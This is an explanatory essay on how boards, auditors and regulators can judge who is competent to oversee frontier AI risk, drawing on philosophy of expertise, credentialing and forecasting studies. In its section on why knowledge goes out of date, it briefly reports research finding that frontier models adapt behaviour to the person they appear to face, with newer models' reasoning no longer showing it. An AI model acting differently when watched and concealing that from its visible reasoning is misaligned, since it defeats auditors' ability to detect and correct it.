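# How to judge who is qualified to oversee AI risk when the field has no credentials

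## Who oversees AI risk and what a credential is

Overseeing AI risk means checking how another party handles the dangers of an AI system, with the power to report, object, approve or refuse. The other party is usually a company that develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The dangers include errors that hurt users, theft of the model, and help for people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons. Overseers sit on company boards or work for audit firms, research nonprofits or government agencies. Employers and governments do not generally accept any degree, licence or examination as proof that someone can do this work.

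AI companies are choosing people to oversee AI risk even though the field has no credentials. In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). By early December, they had agreed to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the year, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

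Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define a qualified assessor, independence, or a proper way to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, so her remedies deserve some caution, but others see the gap too. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September and also asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit.

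### The three roles

Board members hear management's account of a risk, question it, and at some companies can block a release. They get most of their evidence second-hand. Desai sketches a case in which an evaluator finds a serious security flaw in a frontier model and the developer disputes it. Directors must then judge, without running tests themselves, whether the company should test further, repair the model or restrict its release. They need to be able to tell whether management's answers are sound or only persuasive, even though management knows the subject far better than they do.

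An auditor tests a company's claims against evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the auditor queries the model, sometimes in a version without its safeguards, reads incident reports and decision logs, interviews staff, and at the more demanding levels looks for things the company has left out. They estimate that the lightest of their four levels of audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and takes from several weeks to a few months, but they call the cost estimate very uncertain. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

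A regulator writes rules, examines reports and enforces the rules. How much technical skill that takes depends on how much of the auditing the agency does itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mainly American ones. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. An agency that takes part in audits needs staff who could do an auditor's job, while one that only oversees auditors needs staff who can tell a good audit firm from a bad one, a different skill and possibly a harder one to hire for.

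For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests and leave much of the rest to private firms under public supervision. They roughly estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of auditing staff. Some agencies are trying to make better use of the expertise they have. The DRCF (2026), a forum of British regulators, runs a group where members share what they learn from auditing regulated firms' AI systems.

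### Competence, independence and authority

In practice, an overseer in any of the three roles can have competence, independence or authority without the other two, though these properties are easy to confuse. Competence is the ability to do the work well. Independence is freedom from financial, managerial or personal ties that could bias an overseer's judgement. Authority is the legal or contractual power to ensure that a finding has consequences.

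Suppose a company is about to release a model that might help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The staff virologist who designed the safety tests knows better than anyone what the results mean, but her shares will lose value if the launch is delayed. A retired judge on the board owns no shares and can vote against the release, but he cannot tell whether the tests were good. A university researcher with no ties to the company finds a real flaw by using the public product, but she can only publish what she found.

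Real cases are similar. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The post quotes OpenAI's account of early GPT-4 testing by the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. The testers were skilled but had no power over the product, could not train the model further, and never saw the version that OpenAI released.

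Independence is scarce partly because many of the people who understand frontier AI own equity in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and let others take part if they disclose their holdings. They openly accept less independence in exchange for more competence. Auditors can also have ties to a company that aren't financial. In Desai's example, a firm reviews controls it helped to design. An auditor with a desk at the company may also come to like the people there.

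Stein and colleagues add capacity and access to the list, because even a competent and impartial auditor will find little with only two assistants and no documents. Most credentials certify only competence. A licence also gives its holder a kind of authority, and its rules may require independence, but passing an examination can't make someone independent.

### Certification, accreditation, licence and registration

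Writers on AI governance often use these four words loosely. Accountancy, where all four have existed for decades, shows the differences.

| Term | Meaning | Example from American accountancy |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | A body's statement that a person has passed its examination or met its requirements; usually voluntary | The Certified Internal Auditor title, from the Institute of Internal Auditors |
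| Accreditation | A body's statement that an organisation is competent to certify, audit or test others | The accredited standing of a university that examines accounting students |
| Licence | Legal permission to practise, open only to those who show the required qualifications | A state's licence for a certified public accountant |
| Registration | Entry on an official list, which the law may require without any proof of competence | An audit firm's entry with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) |

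One person's career can involve all of them. An accountant takes her degree at an accredited university, passes the professional examination, gains the required experience, and receives a licence from her state. The title "certified public accountant" works as a licence, despite the word "certified." If she wants to audit companies listed on a stock exchange, her firm must also register with the PCAOB, a nonprofit that Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. She may also earn the internal auditor's certificate, which no law requires.

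Registration with the PCAOB alone is weak evidence of a firm's quality. It matters because the board then inspects a sample of the firm's audits and can revoke its registration if the work is bad. So the system checks the school, the person and, later, the work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that can take accreditation away.

The meaning of "registration" varies between countries. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for the market in outside checks on AI, uses "professional registration" to mean that an industry authority has assessed a person's skills against professional standards. That is much closer to a licence than to a place on a list. Below, "registration" means only a place on a list.

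Companies can also hold certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. A company can be certified as meeting it, and UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, has been developing accreditation for the firms that issue these certificates. A client can learn little about the individual auditor from either the company's certificate or the firm's accreditation.

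### Four markers of competence

Because there is no licence for overseeing AI risk, whoever appoints an overseer relies on markers of competence, which are observable signs that suggest a person can do the work. Four are common in AI. Peer reputation is a person's standing among others who work on the same subject. Publications show what a person has studied and how well they argue. Certification shows that a person has met an organisation's requirements. A track record is a person's past judgements or work whose results others can check.

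Krywko introduces Chiodo by his post at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and his statement that he has audited around 30 AI companies. Thirty audits is more experience than most people in the field have, but it is a track record in the strict sense only if someone can find out whether those audits caught the faults that were there. Outsiders currently can't check this for Chiodo or any of his competitors.

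### Why the field has no credentials

The field lacks credentials partly because it is young and has not yet agreed on what an examination would cover. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together. The earliest dated from 2019. About two-thirds proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one, and the proposals spanned more than 28 different approaches. Their search ended in November 2024, so it misses two busy years, but later descriptions are similar. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists a scarcity of standard metrics, certifications and educational programmes. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (June 2026), the British trade association techUK still found no agreed competency framework, no clear career path and no professional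 body.

The field is also small. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier says that very few people are both asking the relevant technical and governance questions and able to answer them. When most candidates know one another, employers can probably hire through acquaintances, and formal credentials add little. That stops working once legislatures and boards that don't know the candidates have to choose.

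Overseeing AI risk also requires knowledge of many subjects. The accountancy body ICAEW wrote in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* that auditing even a company's management of AI takes skills "not naturally present in one person". Research by the UK government with the Alan Turing Institute found that governance audits require more leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessments require deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Every audit role also requires an understanding of risks, regulation, ethics and the sector in question. Chiodo goes further, arguing that each role on the development team needs a counterpart on the audit team, or nobody can audit that role. If he is right, competence belongs mainly to teams, but most professional credentials are given to individuals.

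Knowledge in this field also goes out of date quickly. Standards take years to revise, as Brundage and colleagues point out, while AI capabilities can change within months. Krywko describes an example from August 2026, when researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models adapt their behaviour to the person they appear to be dealing with. The effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. An auditor who had learned to look for such remarks would now find none in newer models, but any certificate she had earned for the technique would still be valid.

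The hardest obstacle, I suspect for most readers as for the field, is that nobody can easily see success.

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. Investigators traced the causes, so Davis and colleagues can name the reviews that fell short. The AI disasters that overseers most want to prevent have not happened. A year without one could mean that the auditor was good, that the auditor was lucky, or that the model was never dangerous. Smaller incidents occur and provide some evidence, but nobody has shown that a person who catches small faults will also catch a catastrophic one.

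Testing candidates directly is also difficult, because an examination needs an answer key. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously hard to build, and that experts agree little on the key risks. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This is feasible now and would expose careless work, but not an error that all the auditors shared.

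People who accept all this still disagree about what to do next. The UK government said that setting up a regulated professional body now "may be premature", and warned that certifying audit processes could suggest a consensus that does not exist. It has backed a consortium, under the computing institute BCS, that will first write a code of ethics and a skills framework. Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up an accreditation programme for auditors, with a basic tier, specialist endorsements, and limited roles for people who hold neither. The dispute is mostly about timing, since the British plan also leads towards certification, probably starting with auditors.

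### The qualifications that do exist

A doctorate in machine learning shows that its holder has done original research on how models learn or behave, and that examiners found it sound. It does not include training in testing a company's internal controls or in standing by a finding that a client disputes. Security certificates cover defending computer systems and sometimes breaking into them. They are relevant to the theft of a model, but much less to what the model itself might do.

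People with audit certificates know how to sample records, test controls and document evidence, but they may be unable to tell whether a test has revealed everything a model can do. Desai, who employs assurance professionals, concedes that neither an assurance background nor a technical one automatically qualifies a person to assess every aspect of an AI system.

A few newer certificates deal specifically with AI. The privacy association IAPP offers one in AI governance, and individuals can qualify as lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, as one practitioner explains in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* The standard covers policies, objectives and processes, but a company could follow a well-documented process and still release a dangerous model. The UK government found it hard to judge the quality of existing AI assurance certificates, and in September 2025 none came from a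 UKAS-accredited organisation. Firms that audit AI were training their own staff because the available courses were expensive and of little practical use to auditors.

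## How an outsider can recognise an expert in theory

A board that appoints an AI auditor usually knows less about AI than the candidates do, so its members can't easily judge the candidates' work themselves. Plato described the same difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Philosophers now call it the novice/expert problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can justifiably trust one expert over a rival without first becoming an expert, and most later work starts from his version of the problem.

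Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to find true answers to new questions in it. Someone with a reputation for expertise may have neither. Goldman also distinguishes a field's main questions from questions about the state of the evidence and who believes what. A candidate might have read every paper on whether AI models deceive their testers, and summarise each camp fairly, yet be wrong about whether a particular model does it. Interviews and literature reviews mostly show how well a candidate can answer the second kind of question.

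Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

### Arguments

A novice can rarely check an expert's premises, but can watch how experts respond to each other in a debate. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than a rival who leaves several unanswered. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor guides, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. Good reasoning isn't enough either. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, perhaps eloquently, but whose predictions are unrelated to what happens.

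Judging experts by how they answer each other's objections works best on AI risk when the dispute is narrow. Suppose an auditor tells a board that a model scored low on a biology test only because the testers cut it off after ten minutes, and the company's head of safety replies by repeating the score. A director with no technical training can see that the reply doesn't address the objection. The method is less useful on whether advanced AI will escape human control, because both sides have had years to prepare answers to each other and the director will hear a fluent case from each.

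### What three endorsements are worth

Goldman argues that counting the experts on each side can mislead a novice, because some of them may only be repeating what others say. He would count a guru and a thousand slavish followers as one opinion, and likewise a rumour that a thousand people repeat.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates for an auditing post are competent, and an endorser backs a competent candidate with probability 0.6 and an incompetent one with probability 0.3.

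| What the board hears | Competent candidates with this support | Incompetent candidates with this support | Chance that the candidate is competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One endorsement | 200 × 0.6 = 120 | 800 × 0.3 = 240 | 120 / 360 = 33% |
| Three independent endorsements | 200 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 43.2 | 800 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 21.6 | 43.2 / 64.8 = 67% |
| Three endorsements that copy one source | 200 × 0.6 = 120 | 800 × 0.3 = 240 | 120 / 360 = 33% |

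Each independent endorsement doubles the odds that a candidate is qualified, so three raise them from 1:4 to 2:1. If the second and third endorsers copy the first, the odds double only once, to 1:2, because those two would have repeated the first endorsement even if the candidate were bad.

Goldman puts the general rule in terms of probabilities. Once X has endorsed the candidate, Y's endorsement is worth the ratio

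P(Y endorses, given that X did and the candidate is competent) / P(Y endorses, given that X did and the candidate is incompetent).

If a second referee always repeats the first one's verdict, her agreement tells a board nothing new about the candidate, because she would agree whether the candidate was good or bad (a likelihood ratio of 1/1). The same is true if she agrees only 80% of the time, provided the figure is 80% for good and bad candidates alike. So a board that knows its referees sometimes disagree still needs some reason to think the later referee would have caught the earlier one's mistake, either because she examined the candidate's work separately or because she looked for flaws in the first referee's reasons.

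Most real endorsements are only partly independent. Suppose that each later referee agrees with the first 90% of the time when the candidate is competent and 75% of the time when not. Three endorsements then leave 97.2 competent candidates and 135 incompetent ones, so 42% are competent, compared with 33% after one endorsement and 67% after three independent ones. AI safety researchers often share employers, funders and friends, so their endorsements are probably also only partly independent, though nobody has measured by how much.

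In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's principle and thinks the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers could count as evidence in at least one way, because they may have chosen their leader well. If twenty capable engineers all defer to the same colleague on model security, their choice is evidence of her reliability, even if none of them checks her individual opinions. Once a board knows how reliable she is, though, their agreement with her adds little on any single question.

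### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement. The certifiers agree that a trainee has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so the credential is about as reliable as their judgement. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

Anyone certifying AI overseers would first have to decide what knowledge is fundamental. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI researchers and professionals, who fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals will pursue some of the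 same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The safety researchers knew that term better but were less familiar with some standard machine-learning concepts. The response rate was only about 10%, and very few respondents were safety researchers, so the percentages are rough. Still, examiners from the two clusters would probably set different exams, and a candidate could fail either one for not knowing the examiners' vocabulary.

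Interests are easier to discover. A board can find out in an afternoon whether a candidate owns shares in an AI company. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, because the other experts a novice consults will share it. In AI, such a bias could understate or overstate the risk, since companies profit when people think their models are safe and some research groups raise money by warning that they are not.

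Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A novice can use them even if she can't judge an expert's answers when they are given, because answers can become easy to check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can infer that that person knows something, without understanding how.

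Outsiders can check some statements about AI risk once enough time has passed, as they can with a predicted eclipse. For example, "Attackers will get round this safeguard within a week of release" can be checked after a week. But "This model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe" either cannot be checked or can be checked only if the catastrophe happens. Goldman adds that a few verified experts can vouch for others and train them, so one good record can support a chain of endorsements. A board could therefore start with people whose checkable claims have held up and ask them about the claims it cannot check.

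### Can lay people really do this?

Goldman ends undecided, calling the outlook "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whom to trust on a scientific question. They can do so by asking whether a speaker has expertise, is honest and responds to criticism, and then whether the trustworthy experts agree.

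Anderson ranks people by expertise, with laypeople at the bottom, then scientists from other fields, then scientists who publish in the field, and its recognised leaders at the top. Her warning signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest and misquotation. To illustrate ignoring criticism, she imagines a person who denies that transitional fossils exist, hears a list of fossils leading from land mammals to whales, and repeats the denial, which a layperson can notice without knowing any palaeontology. She then applies the tests to climate change, where a simple web search leads to major consensus reports and to a literature survey that found no paper rejecting human-caused warming.

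Anderson's method is harder to apply to AI risk. Her ladder of expertise depends on everyone knowing which field the question belongs to, but a leading machine-learning scientist may never have examined a company's safety controls. Anderson also advises lay people to suspend judgement until the experts reach a consensus. A board can suspend judgement about the chance of catastrophe, but it still has to appoint somebody to oversee the risk.

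Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that applying these tests requires the expertise that the novice lacks. Scientists rely on one another all the time, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do it too much. People with credentials appear on both sides of long disputes. Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of people who spread doubt about established science. Even a mechanic's record is ambiguous. If the new brake pads work, the customer learns that he can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a client whose auditor insists on another month of safety testing may still not know whether it was needed. Levy writes of track records that "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". He concludes that people can use such tests to extend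 trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but not to work out whom to trust when they trust nobody or trust the wrong people.

Levy seems right about a citizen watching a long public quarrel. An appointing board has more options than that citizen, or than Goldman's juror, who can't leave the courtroom to investigate a witness. The board can pay two candidates to examine the same evaluation and compare what they find, or give them one with a known fault. But somebody has to plant the fault and mark the answers, and the board has to trust that person, so a weaker form of Levy's point still holds. A board's first adviser may therefore matter more than any later appointment.

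### Talking about the work and doing it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two abilities that Goldman includes under the single word "expert". Contributory expertise is enough knowledge and skill to add to a field's work. Interactional expertise is enough to hold a serious conversation with the people who do that work, but not to do it. Their model for interactional expertise was a sociologist who spends years among physicists and learns to discuss gravitational-wave detectors but couldn't build one.

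Neither ability depends on certificates. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in north-west England, government scientists were reluctant to take advice from the sheep farmers, who knew more about how sheep graze and how rainwater behaves on the hills. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts. They also think that scientists outside their own specialism deserve no more authority on a technical question than other citizens, which would remove a few levels from Anderson's ranking.

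Auditors of frontier AI need contributory expertise, at least as a team. A director, who questions the work without doing it, mostly needs interactional expertise. Having once done some demanding technical work would also help her. Collins and Evans call this "referred expertise" and use it to explain how managers of large physics projects can direct specialists whose work they could not do themselves. A regulator's staff need contributory expertise if they test models themselves, but interactional expertise in AI may be enough if they only supervise audit firms.

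An ordinary job interview is a risky way to choose an auditor because an hour of conversation tests interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do. A candidate who has only that may sound exactly like one who can do the work.

### When expertise can form at all

Some tasks may have no experts. In the 1980s, researchers who studied physicists and chess players tended to admire experts, while those who studied clinical psychologists tended not to. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups disagreed because they had looked at different tasks. People become competent at repetitive, fairly predictable tasks that give them feedback, but much less so at predicting human behaviour in changing conditions.

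Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar view in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, although Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein the skill of people such as firefighters. They agreed that skilled intuition needs stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Without these, experience can produce confidence but no skill. They repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them.

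A person can meet the conditions for only part of a job. Shanteau listed auditors among both the good performers and the poor ones, and told Kahneman and Klein that auditors who are expert with hard data, such as unpaid invoices, may do much worse at spotting signs of fraud. *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that in many accounting tasks, ordinary work is unlikely to provide the experience that expert performance requires. When a CV lists twenty years in audit, it helps to ask which tasks the person received feedback on.

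In AI oversight, finding flaws in an evaluation meets the conditions for expertise fairly well. The test may have given the model too little time, used questions it had seen in training, or counted a refusal as an inability to answer. These faults recur, and an auditor can often confirm one within days by correcting it and rerunning the test. Trainers can also plant faults for practice. An auditor can become reliably better than a beginner at finding known kinds of fault, though she will still miss new kinds.

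Estimating the chance of catastrophe meets neither condition. Overseers have no past AI catastrophe to learn from, and each new generation of models may behave differently from the last. The feedback they do get could mislead them, as it misled the typhoid doctor. An overseer who approves ten releases and sees no disaster may grow sure of her judgement, and so may one who delays ten and sees none. Forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work have a milder form of this problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking forecasters' calibration, and that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

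Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but an overseer can also reason explicitly, setting out assumptions that others can challenge. This is a good reason to ask for her argument about catastrophic risk, but no reason to defer to her gut feeling, however many models she has tested.

### Credentials as signals and as fences

If a task does allow expertise, a certificate might help an outsider find it. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how this can work even when the training teaches nothing. Employers can't see ability directly, but they can infer it from a qualification if able people can earn it more easily than others.

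Suppose a certificate raises an auditor's income by $20,000. Preparing well enough to pass the exam costs a competent candidate $8,000 in fees and time, but would cost an incompetent one $30,000. Only the competent candidate gains by taking it, so an employer can rely on the result. If a cramming course cuts the incompetent candidate's cost to $15,000, both will take the exam, and employers can no longer use the certificate to tell them apart.

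The signal therefore works only if the examination is harder for people who lack the ability that matters. Asking candidates to find a hidden flaw in a real evaluation meets this condition better than a written exam on the clauses of an AI management standard, which is harder for people with bad memories. Spence's reasoning also applies to independence. Few people with weak convictions would give up valuable shares to speak freely about their employer, so doing so is evidence of independence, though not of technical skill.

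Sociologists have been more suspicious of credentials. In 1964 Harold Wilensky described the steps by which many occupations had become professions. People began doing the work full time, then set up training schools, formed an association, campaigned for legal protection, and adopted a formal code of ethics. On his account, an occupation has to persuade the public that its services are uniquely trustworthy, and in doing so it claims exclusive control over a kind of work. Andrew Abbott added in 1988 that professions compete for this control, as psychiatrists and clergy once did over people's personal troubles.

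No profession yet controls AI auditing. Accountants, security assessors, lawyers and machine-learning engineers can each describe the work so that their own training looks essential, and most of them will sincerely believe it. The British consortium under BCS is starting with a code of ethics, the step that Wilensky put last, and legal protection may never follow. A credential can both indicate real skill and keep competitors out, since even a skilled profession earns more when it has less competition. One way to see how far a certificate merely excludes competitors would be to give the same practical test to people with and without it, and to mark the answers without knowing whose they are.

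## Whether expert status predicts good judgement

Researchers in other fields have run tests of this kind. They asked people of high and low standing the same questions, waited for the correct answers or looked them up, and compared the scores. Standing usually predicted scores poorly, although the results are more mixed than popular accounts suggest.

### Tetlock's political forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known of these studies in the 1980s. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts that Tetlock had noticed that highly respected and credentialed analysts disagreed about the Cold War. He recruited 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, and spent about twenty years collecting their forecasts on subjects inside and outside their specialisms. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

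Most questions had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them, as the blogger Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. For example, a question might ask whether a government would lose, keep or gain strength at the next election. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the total at more than 82,000 predictions, and the Long Now Foundation (2007) puts it at 28,000 forecasts. Both may be right, because 28,000 forecasts with three outcomes each would make about 84,000 ratings.

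The experts Tetlock studied picked the right answer less than 33% of the time on average, slightly worse than random guessing, according to Lehrer, a journalist who interviewed him. Tetlock called serious overconfidence his major finding in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. But the experts did far better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that people rarely mention, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

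Among the experts, credentials made almost no difference to how well they forecast. Swedroe's *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs* lists doctorates, years of experience, policy experience and access to classified information among the things that did not matter. Thinking style did make a difference. "Hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, forecast worse than "foxes", who draw on many small ideas and accept ambiguity.

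The most famous experts in the study made the worst forecasts. Swedroe, who summarises the study second-hand in an investment column, calls fame the only predictor of accuracy, but that can't be quite right if thinking style predicted it too. Television producers may prefer guests with one bold idea, who are mostly hedgehogs, so fame itself may not harm judgement. Either way, a board shouldn't count media appearances in a candidate's favour.

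However, everyone in Tetlock's sample was already an established expert. Further credentials may add little among such people even if becoming an expert matters, as the undergraduates' scores suggest it does.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone stated and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

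N is the number of questions, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Event | Happened? | Forecast | Squared error | Constant forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Second | No | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Third | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
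| Average | | | 0.247 | | 0.227 |

The forecaster who gave each event a different probability scores worse than someone who said 0.6 every time, because squaring the errors heavily penalizes her confident miss on the second event. She may still be the better forecaster. Even if 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 were exactly the right probabilities and the events were independent, she would lose to the constant 0.6 about 28% of the time. A board comparing candidates this way would therefore need at least dozens of questions.

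*AI forecasting in 2026* reports scores from October 2025, adjusted for question difficulty. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best AI model scored 0.101.

### Whether peers can pick the best judges

A board might expect peers' opinion of a candidate to be more useful than fame, because peers know the candidate's field. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Expert Status and Performance*, using six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants worked in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, biosecurity and ecology, and ranged from near-beginners to people with decades of experience.

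After short introductions, each participant privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer questions about the workshop's topic. They then answered five to ten factual questions whose answers the researchers knew, some from unpublished experiments. In most workshops, they discussed their answers before answering again.

| Compared with peers' ratings | Correlation, lowest to highest workshop |
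|---|---|
| Self-rating | 0.68 to 0.94 |
| Years of experience | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Qualifications | 0.02 to 0.56 |
| Number of publications | −0.12 to 0.59 |
| Accuracy before discussion | −0.22 to 0.39 |
| Accuracy after discussion | −0.12 to 0.47 |

(For accuracy, a positive number here means that people with higher ratings gave better answers.)

Participants agreed closely about who the experts were, even when most had just met and had heard only a one-minute summary of each person's career. But none of the correlations between expert status and accuracy was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that only a test can identify the most accurate people.

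That claim is a little stronger than their data support. The workshops were small, so a moderate link could easily have gone undetected, and a score based on five to ten questions depends heavily on luck. Weighted by size, the six workshops give an average correlation of about 0.18 between status and accuracy, both before and after discussion. If that figure is right, a board that chose the better-regarded of two candidates would pick the more accurate one roughly 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

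Discussion helped more, improving average accuracy in all six workshops. The group's average answer generally matched or beat that of its best-regarded member, though this comparison somewhat favours the group because it uses that member's answers from before the discussion.

Some credentials have predicted good judgement better in other tests. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Title, employer and age made no clear difference, but the 54 people who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated than the 22 who had published none. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (2025) tested how well people recognised moisture damage around wounds. Those with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time,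 while years of work made no significant difference.

A wound-care qualification covers almost the same task as the test, whereas a doctorate in ecology rarely matches a question about frog numbers so closely. A credential probably predicts judgement better when it is closer to the work. People who were already more careful may have sought out the qualification, but an employer could still rely on it, as Spence's theory of signalling implies.

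### Weighting experts by their answers

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, which he calls the classical model, that weights experts by tested performance rather than status. Analysts ask each expert the questions the client needs answered, such as how often a type of valve will fail. They mix in calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a best guess and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

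Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating experts as statistical hypotheses. If an expert gives ten 90% ranges, about nine should contain the true value. If only four do, the analysts calculate how often an expert whose ranges were sound would do that badly, which is about once in 7,000 attempts, and give this expert almost no weight. The full model also checks how often the true value falls above and below the expert's best guess. The analysts score how narrow the ranges are too, because an expert could almost always include the true value by giving very wide ranges. An expert's weight is the accuracy score multiplied by the narrowness score, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off.

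Analysts used the classical model in 33 commissioned studies between 2006 and March 2015. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, though all had been chosen as experts in their fields. Cooke and colleagues found that weighting experts by their performance improved predictions by 58% over a plain average of the experts' best guesses, while combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights improved them by 29%.

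Critics have questioned how much of the advantage is real. In the usual comparison, analysts use the same calibration questions to choose the weights and to judge the result, which is like picking the students who did best in an exam and then citing that exam as proof of a good choice. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when judged this way.

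Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, suspected that the method's advantage would disappear on questions that were not used to set the experts' weights. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised. He also conceded that accuracy scores based on ten questions often change by a factor of two or three when analysts drop one question.

Analysts can rarely settle the dispute directly, because experts are usually consulted on questions whose answers can't be observed. Instead, they set the weights using some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, left out one question at a time. Both ways of pooling beat relying on the single best expert, but performance weighting lost much of its lead over equal weighting. Colson and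 Cooke set the weights using 80% of the questions, and performance weighting still won in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines statistical accuracy with narrowness of ranges. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weighting was more often statistically accurate.

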